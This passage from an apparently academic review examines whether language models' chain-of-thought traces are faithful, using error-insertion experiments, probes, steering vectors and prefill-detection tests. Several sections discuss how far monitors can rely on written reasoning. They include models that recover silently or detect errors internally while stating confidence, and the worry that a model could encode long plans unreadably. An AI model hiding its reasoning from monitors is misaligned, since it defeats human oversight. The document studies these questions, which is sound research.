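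In Silver and colleagues' test, Gemma 2 27B solved 90.8% of the GSM8K problems without an edit and 12.1% after an edit to its own solution. The smaller Gemma model that Jia and Mu tested recovered in 96.1% of cases on the same dataset. Silver and colleagues didn't restrict their test to problems the model had first solved, but this can explain only a small part of the gap because the model's accuracy without an edit was above 90%. The placement and content of the errors are more likely causes.

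Their results also do not fit the pattern of more propagation on harder tasks. On MATH-500, a harder set of problems than GSM8K, Gemma 2 27B's accuracy fell from 57.8% to 25.4%. It kept 44% of its original accuracy, compared with 13% on GSM8K. One possible reason is that 100 tokens cover a smaller part of a long solution, which leaves the model more room to recover. Difficulty predicts propagation well in Jia and Mu's design, but it may do so less well when researchers insert errors in other ways.

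### The position of the edit

Errors propagated less often when they came later in the trace. Across the three datasets tested with Gemma, the propagation rate fell from 33.5% for edits a quarter of the way through to 27.4% at the midpoint and 22.5% at three quarters. From the quarter point to the three-quarter point, silent recoveries rose from 37.2% to 53.9%, while self-corrections fell from 29.3% to 23.6%. Von Recum and colleagues likewise found that early edits did more harm to reasoning models than later ones.

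Late errors propagate less often than early ones, even though a late edit leaves fewer steps in which to write a correction. The most likely explanation is the correct working before the edit, which may already contain most of the solution.

The number of remaining steps also matters. With one or two steps left, 19.7% of errors propagated, compared with 41.0% when there were nine or more. But the number of remaining steps doesn't explain the whole effect of position. Among traces with three or four steps left, propagation was 29.4% for early edits, 23.1% for middle ones and 30.6% for late ones. Jia and Mu attribute the high figure for late edits mostly to BIG-Bench Hard, where 38.1% of them propagated. Experimenters comparing tasks or models should therefore place the edits at the same points and report each position separately.

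### Low propagation in a reasoning model

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had much lower propagation rates than the other two models on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, even though it solved fewer of the BIG-Bench Hard questions. Jia and Mu attribute this to reasoning training, which they think gave the model a habit of checking its work.

The low rate could have another explanation. Jia and Mu edited the numbered steps that the model writes after its thinking stage, not the thinking itself. If the unedited thinking remained in the model's context, it probably contained a correct solution that the model could copy. The low rate would then show that the model doesn't depend much on the numbered steps, and it would be weak evidence about errors in the thinking.

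The sample was also small and selective, with 1,603 continuations, all from answers with at least four steps after the thinking. The model got only 38.5% of GSM8K questions right under Jia and Mu's settings, compared with about 85% in public results. They attribute the gap to greedy decoding, because the public results used random sampling.

Other evidence suggests that reasoning training helps recovery on some tasks but not all. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) examines unedited traces in which a language model judge had found at least one failure, such as an invalid inference. On MATH-500, reasoning models reached the right answer in 40.8% of these traces, compared with 17.8% for ordinary instruction-trained models. On the logic test LogiQA2, the ordinary models did better, at 24.5% compared with 11.1% for the reasoning models.

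### Deciding what counts as a correction

Jia and Mu first sorted the continuations with a keyword rule that treated words such as "wait" and "actually" as signs of self-correction. Some of the text inserted on MMLU contained those words itself, so the rule counted corrections the model hadn't made. On GSM8K, the rule missed many cases in which the model simply calculated with the right number. Jia and Mu then had a language model, Claude Haiku, classify the ambiguous cases, and the share of silent recoveries on GSM8K rose from 41% to 94.5%.

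The language model's labels depended heavily on its instructions. Jia and Mu had it relabel the 15,336 continuations that had ended in the right answer, using four different prompts. The share labeled as silent recoveries ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%.

Much of the disagreement concerns models that use the right value without comment. In one example, the edited step stated that "not(True)" evaluates to True. Gemma then treated the expression as False and got the right answer without mentioning the error. For their main results, Jia and Mu prompted the judge to count such cases as self-correction, reasoning that the model had corrected the error through its calculation. Under the definitions used here, they are silent recoveries because the model states no correction.

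To find out which labels people would choose, two annotators independently read 500 continuations without seeing the existing labels. They gave the same label in 97.4% of cases. Researchers usually adjust such figures for chance with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The annotators' kappa was 0.93, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance, so people can apply these definitions consistently. But their agreed labels matched the published three-way labels in only 76.0% of cases. The annotators moved 86 of the 119 continuations labeled as self-correction by the main procedure to silent recovery.

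The sample deliberately included many disputed cases, which would tend to lower agreement, but agreement was almost the same (76.7%) in a random subset of 60. The prompt with the strictest definition of self-correction matched the human labels best, at 84.2% compared with 63.0% for the main prompt. This is the prompt that classified 89.2% of recoveries as silent. If its labels are right, open corrections made up only about 8% of all Gemma's continuations, not the 26.9% in the main results. Percentages of "self-correction" from different studies can therefore refer to different behaviour.

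The same difficulty arises when researchers ask whether a trace acknowledges a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three automatic classifiers to 10,276 traces in which a hint had changed the model's answer. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of them, and adding a panel of three language models raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which looked for signs that the hint was a reason for the answer, classified 69.7% as acknowledging it. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models by the panel's method and seventh by Sonnet's.

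Labels like these can be unreliable even when raw agreement looks acceptable. For hints that appealed to someone's stated opinion, the panel's method and Sonnet agreed in 56.5% of cases. Because the panel's method found an acknowledgement almost every time, chance would have produced agreement in about 53.7%, so kappa is only 0.06. Nyandwi and colleagues found better agreement when they compared language models as judges of self-correction in mathematics, but kappa still ranged from 0.53 to 0.82 depending on the pair.

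### How firm the propagation rate is

Propagation is easier to label because it depends mainly on the final answer. The two annotators agreed in every case on whether a continuation was propagation, and their labels matched the published ones in 96.2% of cases. Jia and Mu therefore base their main conclusions on this distinction.

They also point out that the propagation rate was identical under all four prompts, but it had to be, because the judge relabelled only the continuations that had reached the right answer. The identical rate therefore doesn't show that the original count was correct. Under the keyword rule, propagation was 43.0% across the three datasets, compared with 27.8% in the final results.

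Annotators found a more serious problem on BIG-Bench Hard. Of the 35 continuations they read that the rule had labelled as propagation, 14 had ended in the right answer. The mistakes came from the software that extracts the final answer, which in most cases had treated a stray letter "A" in the text as the model's choice.

If 40% of the propagation labels on BIG-Bench Hard are wrong, the true rate is about 25% rather than 40.9%. That is close to the 22.3% on MMLU, where the check found no such mistakes. The estimate is uncertain because 35 cases is a small sample. In the random subset, the annotators found propagation in 6 of 25 continuations on BIG-Bench Hard and 4 of 27 on MMLU, but these samples are also too small to show whether the rates differ. The differences between MMLU subjects are more reliable, as is the high rate on multistep arithmetic, where the answers are whole numbers that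 software can match easily.

Experimenters should report propagation as the main result, after checking a sample of the extracted answers by hand. They should report the split between open corrections and silent recoveries with the full labelling prompt, a comparison with human labels, and the range of splits that other reasonable prompts produce. For Gemma, they might report that, before correcting for extraction errors, 27.8% of continuations ended in a wrong answer. They would also report that 89% of the recoveries were silent under the prompt closest to human judgement, and that this share fell as low as 4% under another prompt. Young makes similar recommendations for studies of hints.

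Comparisons between models need to use the same prompt, but that isn't always enough. A lenient prompt may inflate the measured rate of self-correction more for a model that often recalculates without comment than for one that announces its corrections.

### Whether forced continuation keeps the model from using the question

Forced continuation doesn't stop the model from deriving the answer again from the original question, although Jia and Mu present it as a way to prevent this. In their example of self-correction, a trace has been altered so that a shopper buys 7 apples instead of 3, and the model responds, "Wait, the problem says she buys 3, not 7." The model can write this only by going back to the question.

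Models do the same in real outputs. In a problem about overtime pay, Silver and colleagues changed a rate of 1.2 times normal pay to 1.5 in a solution by Llama 3.3 70B. The model continued from the error for one sentence, then wrote that the problem gave the rate as 1.2 and recalculated. Von Recum and colleagues inserted a passage about the American Civil War into a reasoning model's trace. The model noted that its problem was about a two-digit number and went back to solving it.

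The model's access to the question matters most for silent recoveries. When Gemma recovers on GSM8K without comment, it may have recomputed the value from the question, which the method is meant to rule out.

Blocking the direct path from the question to the answer requires a change to the model's processing. Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw information from earlier tokens. *CASE* (2026) describes a mask that sets the attention scores from the answer's tokens to the question's tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. If z is the question, h the internal states at the positions of the trace, and y the answer, then under the mask

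p(y | z, h) = p(y | h)

Once the states of the trace are fixed, the question has no further direct influence on the answer. In a forced continuation, though, the model writes new reasoning before it answers. If those new steps can attend to the question, the model can recover the right value from it and use that value in the answer, so the experimenter would have to mask the question from the new steps as well. Even then, the states in h may already contain information from the question, because the model could attend to it when processing the original trace.

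### Whether a written correction can determine the answer

Jia and Mu also claim that the written chain of thought did not determine a recovered answer, but they overlook the text the model writes after the edit. Suppose the model continues the egg example with "Wait, 3 × 12 is 36, so 36 − 5 = 31" and answers 31. The written correction may have determined the answer, even though the 38 did not. In that case, the recovery is evidence that the answer depends on the trace.

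Text that prompts a correction can change answers. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after an error in the model's own reply, average accuracy rose by 156% in models without reasoning training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Yang and colleagues found gains from a similar phrase in reasoning models.

The effect of adding "Wait" depends on the error it follows. Von Recum and colleagues measured the share of logic problems that each reasoning model solved in most of its continuations. Adding "Wait" after an inserted wrong step raised this share by less than 1 percentage point, perhaps because the models already recovered from nearly all such errors. Adding it after the start of an unrelated chain of thought, inserted a tenth of the way through the trace, raised the share by 20.5 points.

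These experiments show that later text can produce a recovery, but the experimenter supplied the crucial word. The evidence is mixed on whether corrections the model writes itself drive the answer. Nyandwi and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model solve each of 250 mathematics problems eight times. On the same problem, traces with self-correction were right 27 percentage points more often, on average, than traces without it. This is a correlation, and a model may be more likely to correct itself when it is already close to the solution.

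Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tested the causal role of individual reasoning steps, including steps where a model checks its own work. They made small random changes to the numbers in the earlier steps, left a correct check in place, and had the model answer immediately. The model followed the check and answered correctly in one of their examples, but in another it ignored a correct check and followed the errors.

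To measure this, they compare the probability of the original answer when a step is intact with its probability when the numbers in that step are altered. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier steps altered. Their score is the average size of the two effects:

score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

For an open correction, the second effect is the useful one, because the trace already contains an error. In the egg example, it would be

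P(31 | "3 × 12 = 38", "Wait, 3 × 12 is 36") − P(31 | "3 × 12 = 38", "Wait, 3 × 12 is 39")

If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the effect is 0.7, and the recovery depends largely on the written correction. If both are 0.9, the model may have worked out 31 without using the correction, or it may have repaired the new error. A small effect is therefore as ambiguous here as it was for the original edit.

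## What a silent recovery shows about faithfulness

When a model recovers after its reasoning trace is edited, some researchers conclude that the trace does not contribute to the answer, and others that the model did what a good reasoner should. They disagree partly because they don't separate whether the model should have recovered from whether it should have made the recovery explicit.

### The dispute over unfaithfulness

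The harshest reading is that a trace is decorative if the model can contradict it without comment. Jia and Mu use that word for traces on easy tasks, where they think the model does not use its written reasoning and the text carries no signal for a monitor. This reading is persuasive in one respect. If a model answers 31 whether a line contains 36 or 38, nobody can predict the answer from that line, whatever happened inside the network.

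Jia and Mu also found that continuations ending in a wrong answer reused more of the inserted wording than silent recoveries did. The lower reuse in silent recoveries could mean either that the model ignored the inserted text or that it read the error and avoided it.

Open corrections don't support the view that the written reasoning is decorative. The model must process the 38 to correct it, and its answer follows from the corrected text.

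The essay *the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated* also defends silent recoveries. If faithfulness means that the answer must follow the text, a model given false text can pass the test only by giving an answer it has reason to think is wrong. A model that aims to be truthful will fail, and one that knows more answers will fail more often. Passing would also be weak evidence of faithfulness, because the answer might depend on an argument hidden in the wording. The essay adds that an edit puts the model in a situation it would not have created itself, so its reaction may tell us little about the traces it writes unaided.

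Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), consider instead how a silent recovery affects the reader. In their example, a model calculates the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12. It first gives the hypotenuse as 16, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the legs without mentioning the change, and gets the correct answer, 30. Someone who used the 16 would get 33. The written steps therefore mislead the reader about how the model reached its answer.

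In a 2026 revision, Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful trace. Changing a step should change the conclusion (causal relevance), the conclusion should depend on the reasoning (causal dependence), the trace should include every critical cause (completeness), and the steps should be valid (soundness). They judge that silent correction violates all four, except that causal dependence sometimes holds because even a wrong step can help the model towards its conclusion. They still call such a trace "partially useful", and note that a reader can spot the inconsistency without access to the model.

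The condition of causal relevance is hard to apply to an editing test. Under this condition, a step is irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. A model that openly corrects every inserted error would fail this check at every step, even though its text explains exactly what it did.

The essay and the paper are mostly compatible. The essay defends the person who answers "French" after hearing themselves say that everyone in France speaks Italian, while Barez and colleagues object to leaving the false sentence uncorrected. The best response would be to say that the earlier sentence was wrong and then answer "French".

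Who wrote the error also matters. In the triangle example, the model wrote 16 itself, so the trace is an inaccurate record of the model's own work. In an editing test, the experimenter wrote the false line, and only the text after it is the model's account. A model that moves straight to "36 − 5 = 31" leaves something out but writes nothing false.

Zaman and Srivastava make a similar distinction when they treat an omitted hint as a loss of detail, because a few sentences can't record all of a model's parallel computation. In some models, over half of the traces that one test flagged for omitting a hint passed other faithfulness tests. Their evidence does not cover inserted errors, where the omission leaves a false statement in the trace that can mislead the reader.

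### Recovery after the thinking has ended

Phan and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on silent recovery. For each question, they had GPT-5 write the opening of a train of thought, with the opening ending in an arithmetic mistake. They placed the same opening at the start of four reasoning models' thinking and let each model finish thinking and answer. A small model then judged the conclusion of the thinking and the final answer separately.

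Three of the models were the DeepSeek-R1 versions with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K, they recovered late in 55% to 78% of cases and corrected the error openly in less than 6%. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, corrected the error openly in 42.7% of GSM8K cases and recovered silently in 20.1%. On the harder MATH500, it corrected the error openly in 81.9% of cases. Models therefore differ greatly in how often they correct errors openly, even when the questions and errors are identical.

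The researchers call the silent recoveries "hidden self-correction", but the correct calculation often appears in the output. In the example that ends in $18, a woman has 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. The model's thinking carries the error "3 + 4 = 6" through to a result of $20. The answer section then gives a complete new solution, including "3 + 4 = 7", with no mention of the earlier error. The output doesn't show why the model wrote 7. It may have detected the error, or it may just have added 3 and 4 again.

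### Memory, re-solving and repair

Phan and colleagues tested two other explanations: that the models had memorized the answers, and that they ignored the thinking and solved the problem from scratch. The table shows how often each model left the error uncorrected in its thinking but still gave the right answer on GSM8K.

| Model | Original test | New problems | Question hidden | Answer refers to the thinking | Thinking stopped at the error |
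|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, 8B | 55% | 69% | 41% | 32% | 67% |
| R1, 14B | 77% | 71% | 62% | 55% | 78% |
| R1, 32B | 74% | 72% | 67% | 63% | 80% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20% | 49% | 12% | 12% | 81% |

A test for memorization used GPT-5 to change the numbers, names and setting of every problem. For instance, a problem about a woman's eggs became one about a man's oranges. Silent recovery remained common, so the models can't have been reciting remembered answers. They may still have recognized the type of problem, because the new versions kept the original solution structure.

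To test whether the model bypasses its thinking, the researchers hid the question when the model wrote its final answer, leaving only the faulty thinking. The recovery rate fell by 7 to 15 percentage points but stayed well above zero. The researchers conclude that the model does not simply ignore its thinking. That is true when the question is hidden, because the model can then get the numbers only from its thinking.

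But the trace usually repeats the facts of the problem. In the published example, it still contains the 16 eggs, the 3 the woman eats, the 4 she uses for muffins, and the $2 price. The model can solve the problem again from these facts without using the edited number, 6. If the question is hidden, the model can't bypass the whole trace, but it can still bypass the edited number, which is what matters here.

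In another version, the researchers began the final answer with "Based on my thinking above", and the recovery rate fell by 11 to 24 points in the R1 models. The phrase evidently made the models more likely to accept the conclusion of their thinking, which suggests that they relied on it less without the phrase. But the phrase doesn't force them to use the thinking, so the remaining recoveries could still be bypasses.

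The best evidence that the models were re-solving the problem is in the last column of the table, where the researchers ended the thinking right after the error, before the model could reach a conclusion. R1-32B gave the correct answer in 80% of these cases. When it continued thinking, it almost always carried the error to a wrong conclusion, yet it still answered correctly in 74% to 80% of cases, counting the few in which it openly corrected the error. R1-14B answered correctly in 78% of cases when its thinking was cut off and in 77% to 83% when it continued.

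If the answer depended much on the thinking, a full derivation ending in "$20" should have done more damage than a single bad sum. It did little or no damage in the two larger models. R1-8B lost 6 to 12 points, so its answers probably depended on the thinking somewhat more. Phan and colleagues take the high recovery rate after interrupted thinking as a sign of even stronger self-correction, but a model that works out the answer from the beginning would also recover at a high rate.

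The new problems therefore rule out memorized answers, but none of these checks shows that the recovery was silent repair rather than bypass. The problems themselves are the limitation, because a model needs the 3 and the 4 to repair "3 + 4 = 6", and with both numbers it can also do the sum without looking at the 6.

### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues also looked for signs of repair inside the network. As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each token and layer. The researchers took 1,000 GSM8K training questions and paired an ordinary run on each with a run in which an inserted error had spoiled the thinking. Both runs had to end in the right answer. They averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each final answer, subtracted one average from the other, and took the mean of these differences:

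v = mean of (h with the error − h without the error)

They call v the critique vector. When they translated it into the words it makes more likely, the top candidates included "Wait" and "however" for R1-32B, and "wrongly" and "Nope" for Qwen3-4B.

They then changed the model's behaviour by adding a multiple of v to its hidden states while it wrote, a technique called steering:

h′ = h + αv

Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the GSM8K problems with inserted errors rose from 77% to nearly 90% with α = 1 and fell to just above 50% with α = −1. Steering towards v also helped the models find mistakes in solutions they were asked to check.

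The drop to about 50% is good evidence that something related to v helps the model recover. Subtracting v also lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on unedited GSM8K problems, but only by about 7 points, so general damage probably doesn't explain the whole effect. However, the accuracy figures combine open and silent recoveries, and Qwen3-4B makes many open corrections. The vector could work mainly by making the model output "wait" more often or solve the problem again.

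Another problem is that v may partly represent the presence of faulty text, because only one run in each pair used to obtain it has faulty thinking above the answer. To check, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads hidden states, to tell the two kinds of run apart. They then applied it to runs in which the model had failed to recover, and it labelled 64% to 68% of these as recoveries. They regard this as close to the 50% expected from guessing, and contrast it with about 99% for real recoveries. But a probe that detected recovery should have given that label to very few failures, so this one seems to respond to faulty thinking as well.

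A new probe, trained on runs with an inserted error, separated recoveries from failures well. But the recoveries contain a correct solution and the failures a wrong one, so the probe may only be detecting which kind of solution the model is writing. Evidence of repair would have to come from before the model begins the correct sum, as a signal that it has detected the error.

### Inserted errors and natural errors

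If models had a general ability to repair their reasoning silently, we would expect them to use it on their own mistakes. Phan and colleagues ran the same four models on GSM8K without inserting anything. Right answers after wrong thinking were very rare, making up 1.9% of all runs for R1-8B and 0.5% or less for the others.

These figures can't be compared directly with the 55% to 78% for inserted errors, because most unedited runs contain no wrong thinking to recover from. R1-8B's thinking was wrong in 17.5% of runs, of which 15.6 points ended in a wrong answer and 1.9 points in a right one. Its recovery rate was therefore

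1.9 / (1.9 + 15.6) ≈ 11%

| Model | Wrong thinking, wrong answer | Wrong thinking, right answer | Recovery rate after wrong thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, 8B | 15.6% | 1.9% | 11% |
| R1, 14B | 6.8% | 0.5% | 7% |
| R1, 32B | 5.0% | 0.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.9% | 0.2% | 5% |

The counts behind these rates are small. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so R1-8B recovered about 25 times out of 231, and R1-14B about 7 times out of 96. Even so, the gap between R1-8B's rate here and its equivalent rate after an inserted error is far too large to be chance. After an inserted error, its thinking stayed wrong in at least about 94% of runs, which puts the equivalent recovery rate between 55% and 59%.

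Phan and colleagues conclude that models do not use their critique ability unless someone inserts an error. But the rates for inserted and natural errors come from different sets of problems. The researchers inserted errors into every problem, including the large majority that the model could solve, whereas natural errors are concentrated in problems that the model finds hard and may be unable to solve at all.

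Problem difficulty alone could explain the gap. If R1-8B recovered from inserted errors 11% of the time on the 17.5% of problems where its own thinking goes wrong, and about 64% of the time on the rest, it would recover 55% of the time overall. A model that handled natural and inserted errors identically on any given problem could therefore produce both the 11% and the 55% figures. A fairer test would use problems that the model solves on only some attempts, and compare its own failed traces with traces that contain an inserted error.

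Inserted errors also differ from natural ones. Another model wrote the inserted errors, and one like "3 + 4 = 6" includes the numbers needed to fix it. A natural mistake may be a misreading that affects everything after it, and the table includes it only if the model failed to correct it while thinking.

Two other studies suggest that models have particular trouble correcting their own mistakes. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) analysed 15,200 traces from four open models and found that the models failed to correct themselves mainly because they did not detect errors as they wrote. Even when given the location of an error, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems, which supports the view that natural errors tend to fall on problems the model can't solve.

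*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* describes an attempt to train self-correction by inserting errors into reasoning and teaching models to recognize and correct them. The models got only slightly better at correcting their own errors, even though the inserted errors covered the natural types well. When a model caught its own mistake, it often repeated it. A high recovery rate on inserted errors is therefore a poor guide to how models handle their own errors in ordinary use.

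Natural recoveries can look much more common when they are counted differently. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks each step of reasoning against a supplied text, found that 49.5% of traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer. In one of its examples, the model filled a gap with remembered knowledge that happened to be right. In another, it partly recognized the problem and adjusted its conclusion. But *GRACE* counts any trace with an unfaithful step, while Phan and colleagues count only traces whose thinking reached a wrong conclusion. The 49.5% doesn't contradict the 11%, because a model's thinking can easily include an unfaithful step and still reach the right conclusion.

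### Signals that a trace is wrong

A model's hidden states may contain information about errors even when its text doesn't. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on 100 mathematics problems to predict from a model's hidden state whether an unedited trace would end in a wrong answer. They tested it on 200 other problems.

The probe's AUROC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong trace a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Among the five models with results on new problems, the probe did best on Qwen2.5-3B, with an AUROC of 0.95. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 came second at 0.85, and the lowest score was 0.72.

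Qwen2.5-3B rated its confidence at an average of 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for correct ones. The hidden state after the first reasoning step predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier using the words of that step. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their mistakes internally while expressing confidence in them.

The probe may simply be detecting hard problems early on. To test this, the researchers compared correct and wrong traces for the same problem. Wrong traces scored clearly higher in three of four ordinary models, so difficulty isn't the whole explanation there. In the DeepSeek model, they scored slightly lower, but only 14 problems had both kinds of trace. The text classifier used only word frequencies, so a more capable method might have found more signs of trouble in the same sentences.

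The researchers then tried to use the signal to fix the reasoning:

- They subtracted the error direction from the hidden states as the model wrote. Accuracy rose by at most 4 points, and strong steering lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6.
- They generated several traces and kept the one the probe rated best. With 12 traces from the 3-billion-parameter model, this gave 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for a majority vote.
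- They asked the model to try again. Accuracy fell by 3 points when it always retried, and rose by 1 point when it retried only traces known to be wrong.
- They copied hidden states from correct traces into new ones. Full replacement cut the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and an equal blend of old and new cut it to zero.

Yuan and colleagues call the signal "diagnostic, not causal", and compare it to a thermometer that measures a fever but can't cure it. This doesn't quite fit their finding that subtracting the error direction raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 47% on problems with mixed outcomes. The gain may be noise, since the model had only 13 such problems in a related test.

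These failures are also weaker evidence than the researchers suggest. The direction that best predicts errors may not be the one the model uses to correct them, and copying hidden states between different texts can disrupt the model whether or not the signal has any function. Jia and Mu got similar results with inserted errors. Their probes could predict whether a model would recover or follow the edit, but steering along a single direction never reliably changed the outcome. Steering along a combination of eight directions changed it in about 25% of the cases where the model had followed the edit.

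Yuan and colleagues found that models carried a readable signal of the error in traces that ended with the wrong answer. Detecting such a signal after an edit would therefore not prove that the model had used it to recover silently.

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, found the same gap between the information present and the information the model uses. They copied the hidden state of one token from a written-out solution into a run where the model had to answer the same question without showing any steps. They repeated this for every token and about half the layers. For over 99% of GSM8K problems, at least one copy led to the right answer. This was true even of nearly all the problems that Llama 3.1 8B had got wrong in its original trace.

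The 99% comes from a very large search in which most individual copies failed. Many of the successful copies worked by making the model write out its steps despite the instruction not to. When Llama wrote out its steps in full, it answered correctly 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when it gave only an answer. Some copies may therefore have prompted the model to solve the problem again rather than supplying the solution. Random replacements of the same size reproduced only 20.7% of the successes, so the content of the hidden states mattered. But the original model had the same states available and still answered wrongly.

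### What each outcome supports

The conclusions that an experimenter can draw depend on the outcome, and for silent recovery they are modest.

| Outcome | Does the answer depend on the text? | Is the text faithful? | Can a monitor rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propagation | Yes, in that run, if the answer is the one the edit implies | Unknown, because the text may still misdescribe the computation | The edited step helps predict the answer |
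| Open correction | The model processed the error, and the correction may have determined the answer | No evidence against it | Yes, if the monitor reads as far as the correction |
| Silent recovery | Unknown, because the model may have repaired or bypassed the edit | Incomplete if the model repaired the edit silently, and otherwise unknown | The edited step alone does not predict the answer |

A silent recovery is somewhat worse for faithfulness when the model first adopts the error in its own words. In the $20 example, the model built on the 6 from the false line, stated a conclusion, and then gave a different answer without explanation. Someone who read only the thinking would have expected the wrong answer.

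A monitor can catch this kind of mismatch by comparing the thinking with the final answer. In the unedited GSM8K runs, the thinking and the answer were both right or both wrong at least 97% of the time for all four models. The rate of silent reversals after an inserted error therefore greatly overstates how often they occur in ordinary output. This agreement between thinking and answer doesn't prove that the thinking caused the answer.

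Monitoring may also not require complete faithfulness. Experiments by the evaluation organization METR, reported in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), suggest that traces might contain enough information to monitor models in practice, even if they omit some of what influenced a decision. Yuan and colleagues, however, argue that auditing traces is unreliable because the text doesn't reveal the errors. Their evidence comes from unintended mistakes in mathematics, and a plan to do something harmful may leave more evidence in the text.

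The amount of hidden reasoning also matters. In a comment on nostalgebraist's essay, maxnadeau argues that the most dangerous unfaithful traces are those in which a model encodes a long chain of reasoning that humans can't read, because this would let it make complex plans unobserved. Replacing a 6 with a 7 takes one short calculation. Doing this silently in three quarters of cases doesn't show that a model could work through a long plan without writing it down.

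## Replacing handwritten edits with text the model resamples

In nearly every test so far, an experimenter, a program or another model wrote the altered text. The tested model may respond to such text partly because it would never have written it.

Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point in the trace, and off-policy otherwise. Changing 36 to 38 in the egg example is off-policy for any model that reliably multiplies 3 by 12. An on-policy replacement would be another step the model sometimes takes there, such as starting with one box and writing "12 − 5 = 7".

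### Why foreign text may provoke repair

Models that have been through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, process their own text differently from other text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured this difference using entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few next tokens. They had five models answer the same 20 prompts and then read one another's answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The gap was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

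Part of the explanation is surprise, which is high when a token had a low probability. The researchers added one token to a fixed context and measured how the entropy changed for the next one. The relationship was roughly linear:

ΔH / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

Here H is the entropy before the token, S is the token's surprise, ΔH is the change in entropy, and a and β are fitted constants. A token that is more surprising than expected makes the model less certain about what comes next. Strengthening the model's internal representation of surprise also raised entropy, so the representation is probably part of the cause.

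A capable model assigns very low probability to "38" after "3 × 12 =". If its predictions then become less certain, normally unlikely continuations such as "Wait" become more probable. Text the model didn't write could plausibly trigger self-repair this way, but Asvin G. and Lindsey measured entropy and did not measure corrections. They also compared whole answers, while an editing test may change only one number in a trace the model otherwise wrote itself.

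### Whether models notice an edit

Models are poor at reporting that someone has edited their reasoning. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* tests four open models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. The researchers altered half of the traces, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The models did no better than chance without a warning that the trace might have changed, and modestly better with one, though often not by a statistically significant margin. On two of the three question sets, most results were no better than chance even when the researchers deleted the second half of the trace.

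The models also struggled to find an edit even after the researchers told them that there was one and what kind it was. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, they located an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but a paraphrased or missing step in less than 10%. They detected changes to other models' traces about as well as changes to their own. None of the edits was a wrong calculation, however, so the results don't show how often models detect the kind of error that most editing tests insert.

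In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that some commercial models are better at detecting prefills, which are text that an experimenter places in the model's own output for it to continue. In one experiment, they replaced one of the assistant's turns in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models whether a turn was original. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing. When the researchers simply asked the models to continue, the models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

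A model can also reject foreign text without reporting it as foreign. Wang and colleagues asked models to choose between harmless options, such as indie and blockbuster games, and inserted reasoning that argued against each model's usual choice. Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual choice in 48.6% of cases. In about half of these, it later said that the inserted text was its own. Across all the models and kinds of insertion, detecting the insertion was almost uncorrelated with resisting it (r = 0.08).

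These answers may understate what the model could detect, because the researchers made it answer without reasoning first. With the most helpful prompt they tried, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the insertions in its thinking. But a low detection rate doesn't imply a low repair rate, because a model can repair an error without suspecting tampering. If it reads "3 × 12 = 38" and checks the arithmetic, it can write 36 whether it attributes the mistake to itself or to someone else.

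Different cues seem to drive the two responses. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether models reported the text as foreign, while a mismatch with their preferences mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer. Software can also add cues by accident. In one test, a program put hidden formatting tags into some messages, and Opus 4.5 cited them as a reason for its judgement. Experimenters should therefore inspect the exact text the model receives, not just what appears on screen.

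Outside researchers can't run these tests on many closed models because the companies' interfaces don't let them write into the hidden reasoning. Wang and colleagues worked around this by putting the text between visible thinking tags, which they acknowledge is not the same thing. The restriction also rules out the next method, which requires the model to continue from a partial trace.

### Having the model write the step again

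Instead of writing a replacement, the experimenter can have the model produce one. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this for individual tokens and found that a single one, sometimes a punctuation mark, could lead to a very different outcome. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did it for sentences. To test a sentence S, their procedure is:

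1. Keep everything up to and including S, and have the model write the rest 100 times.
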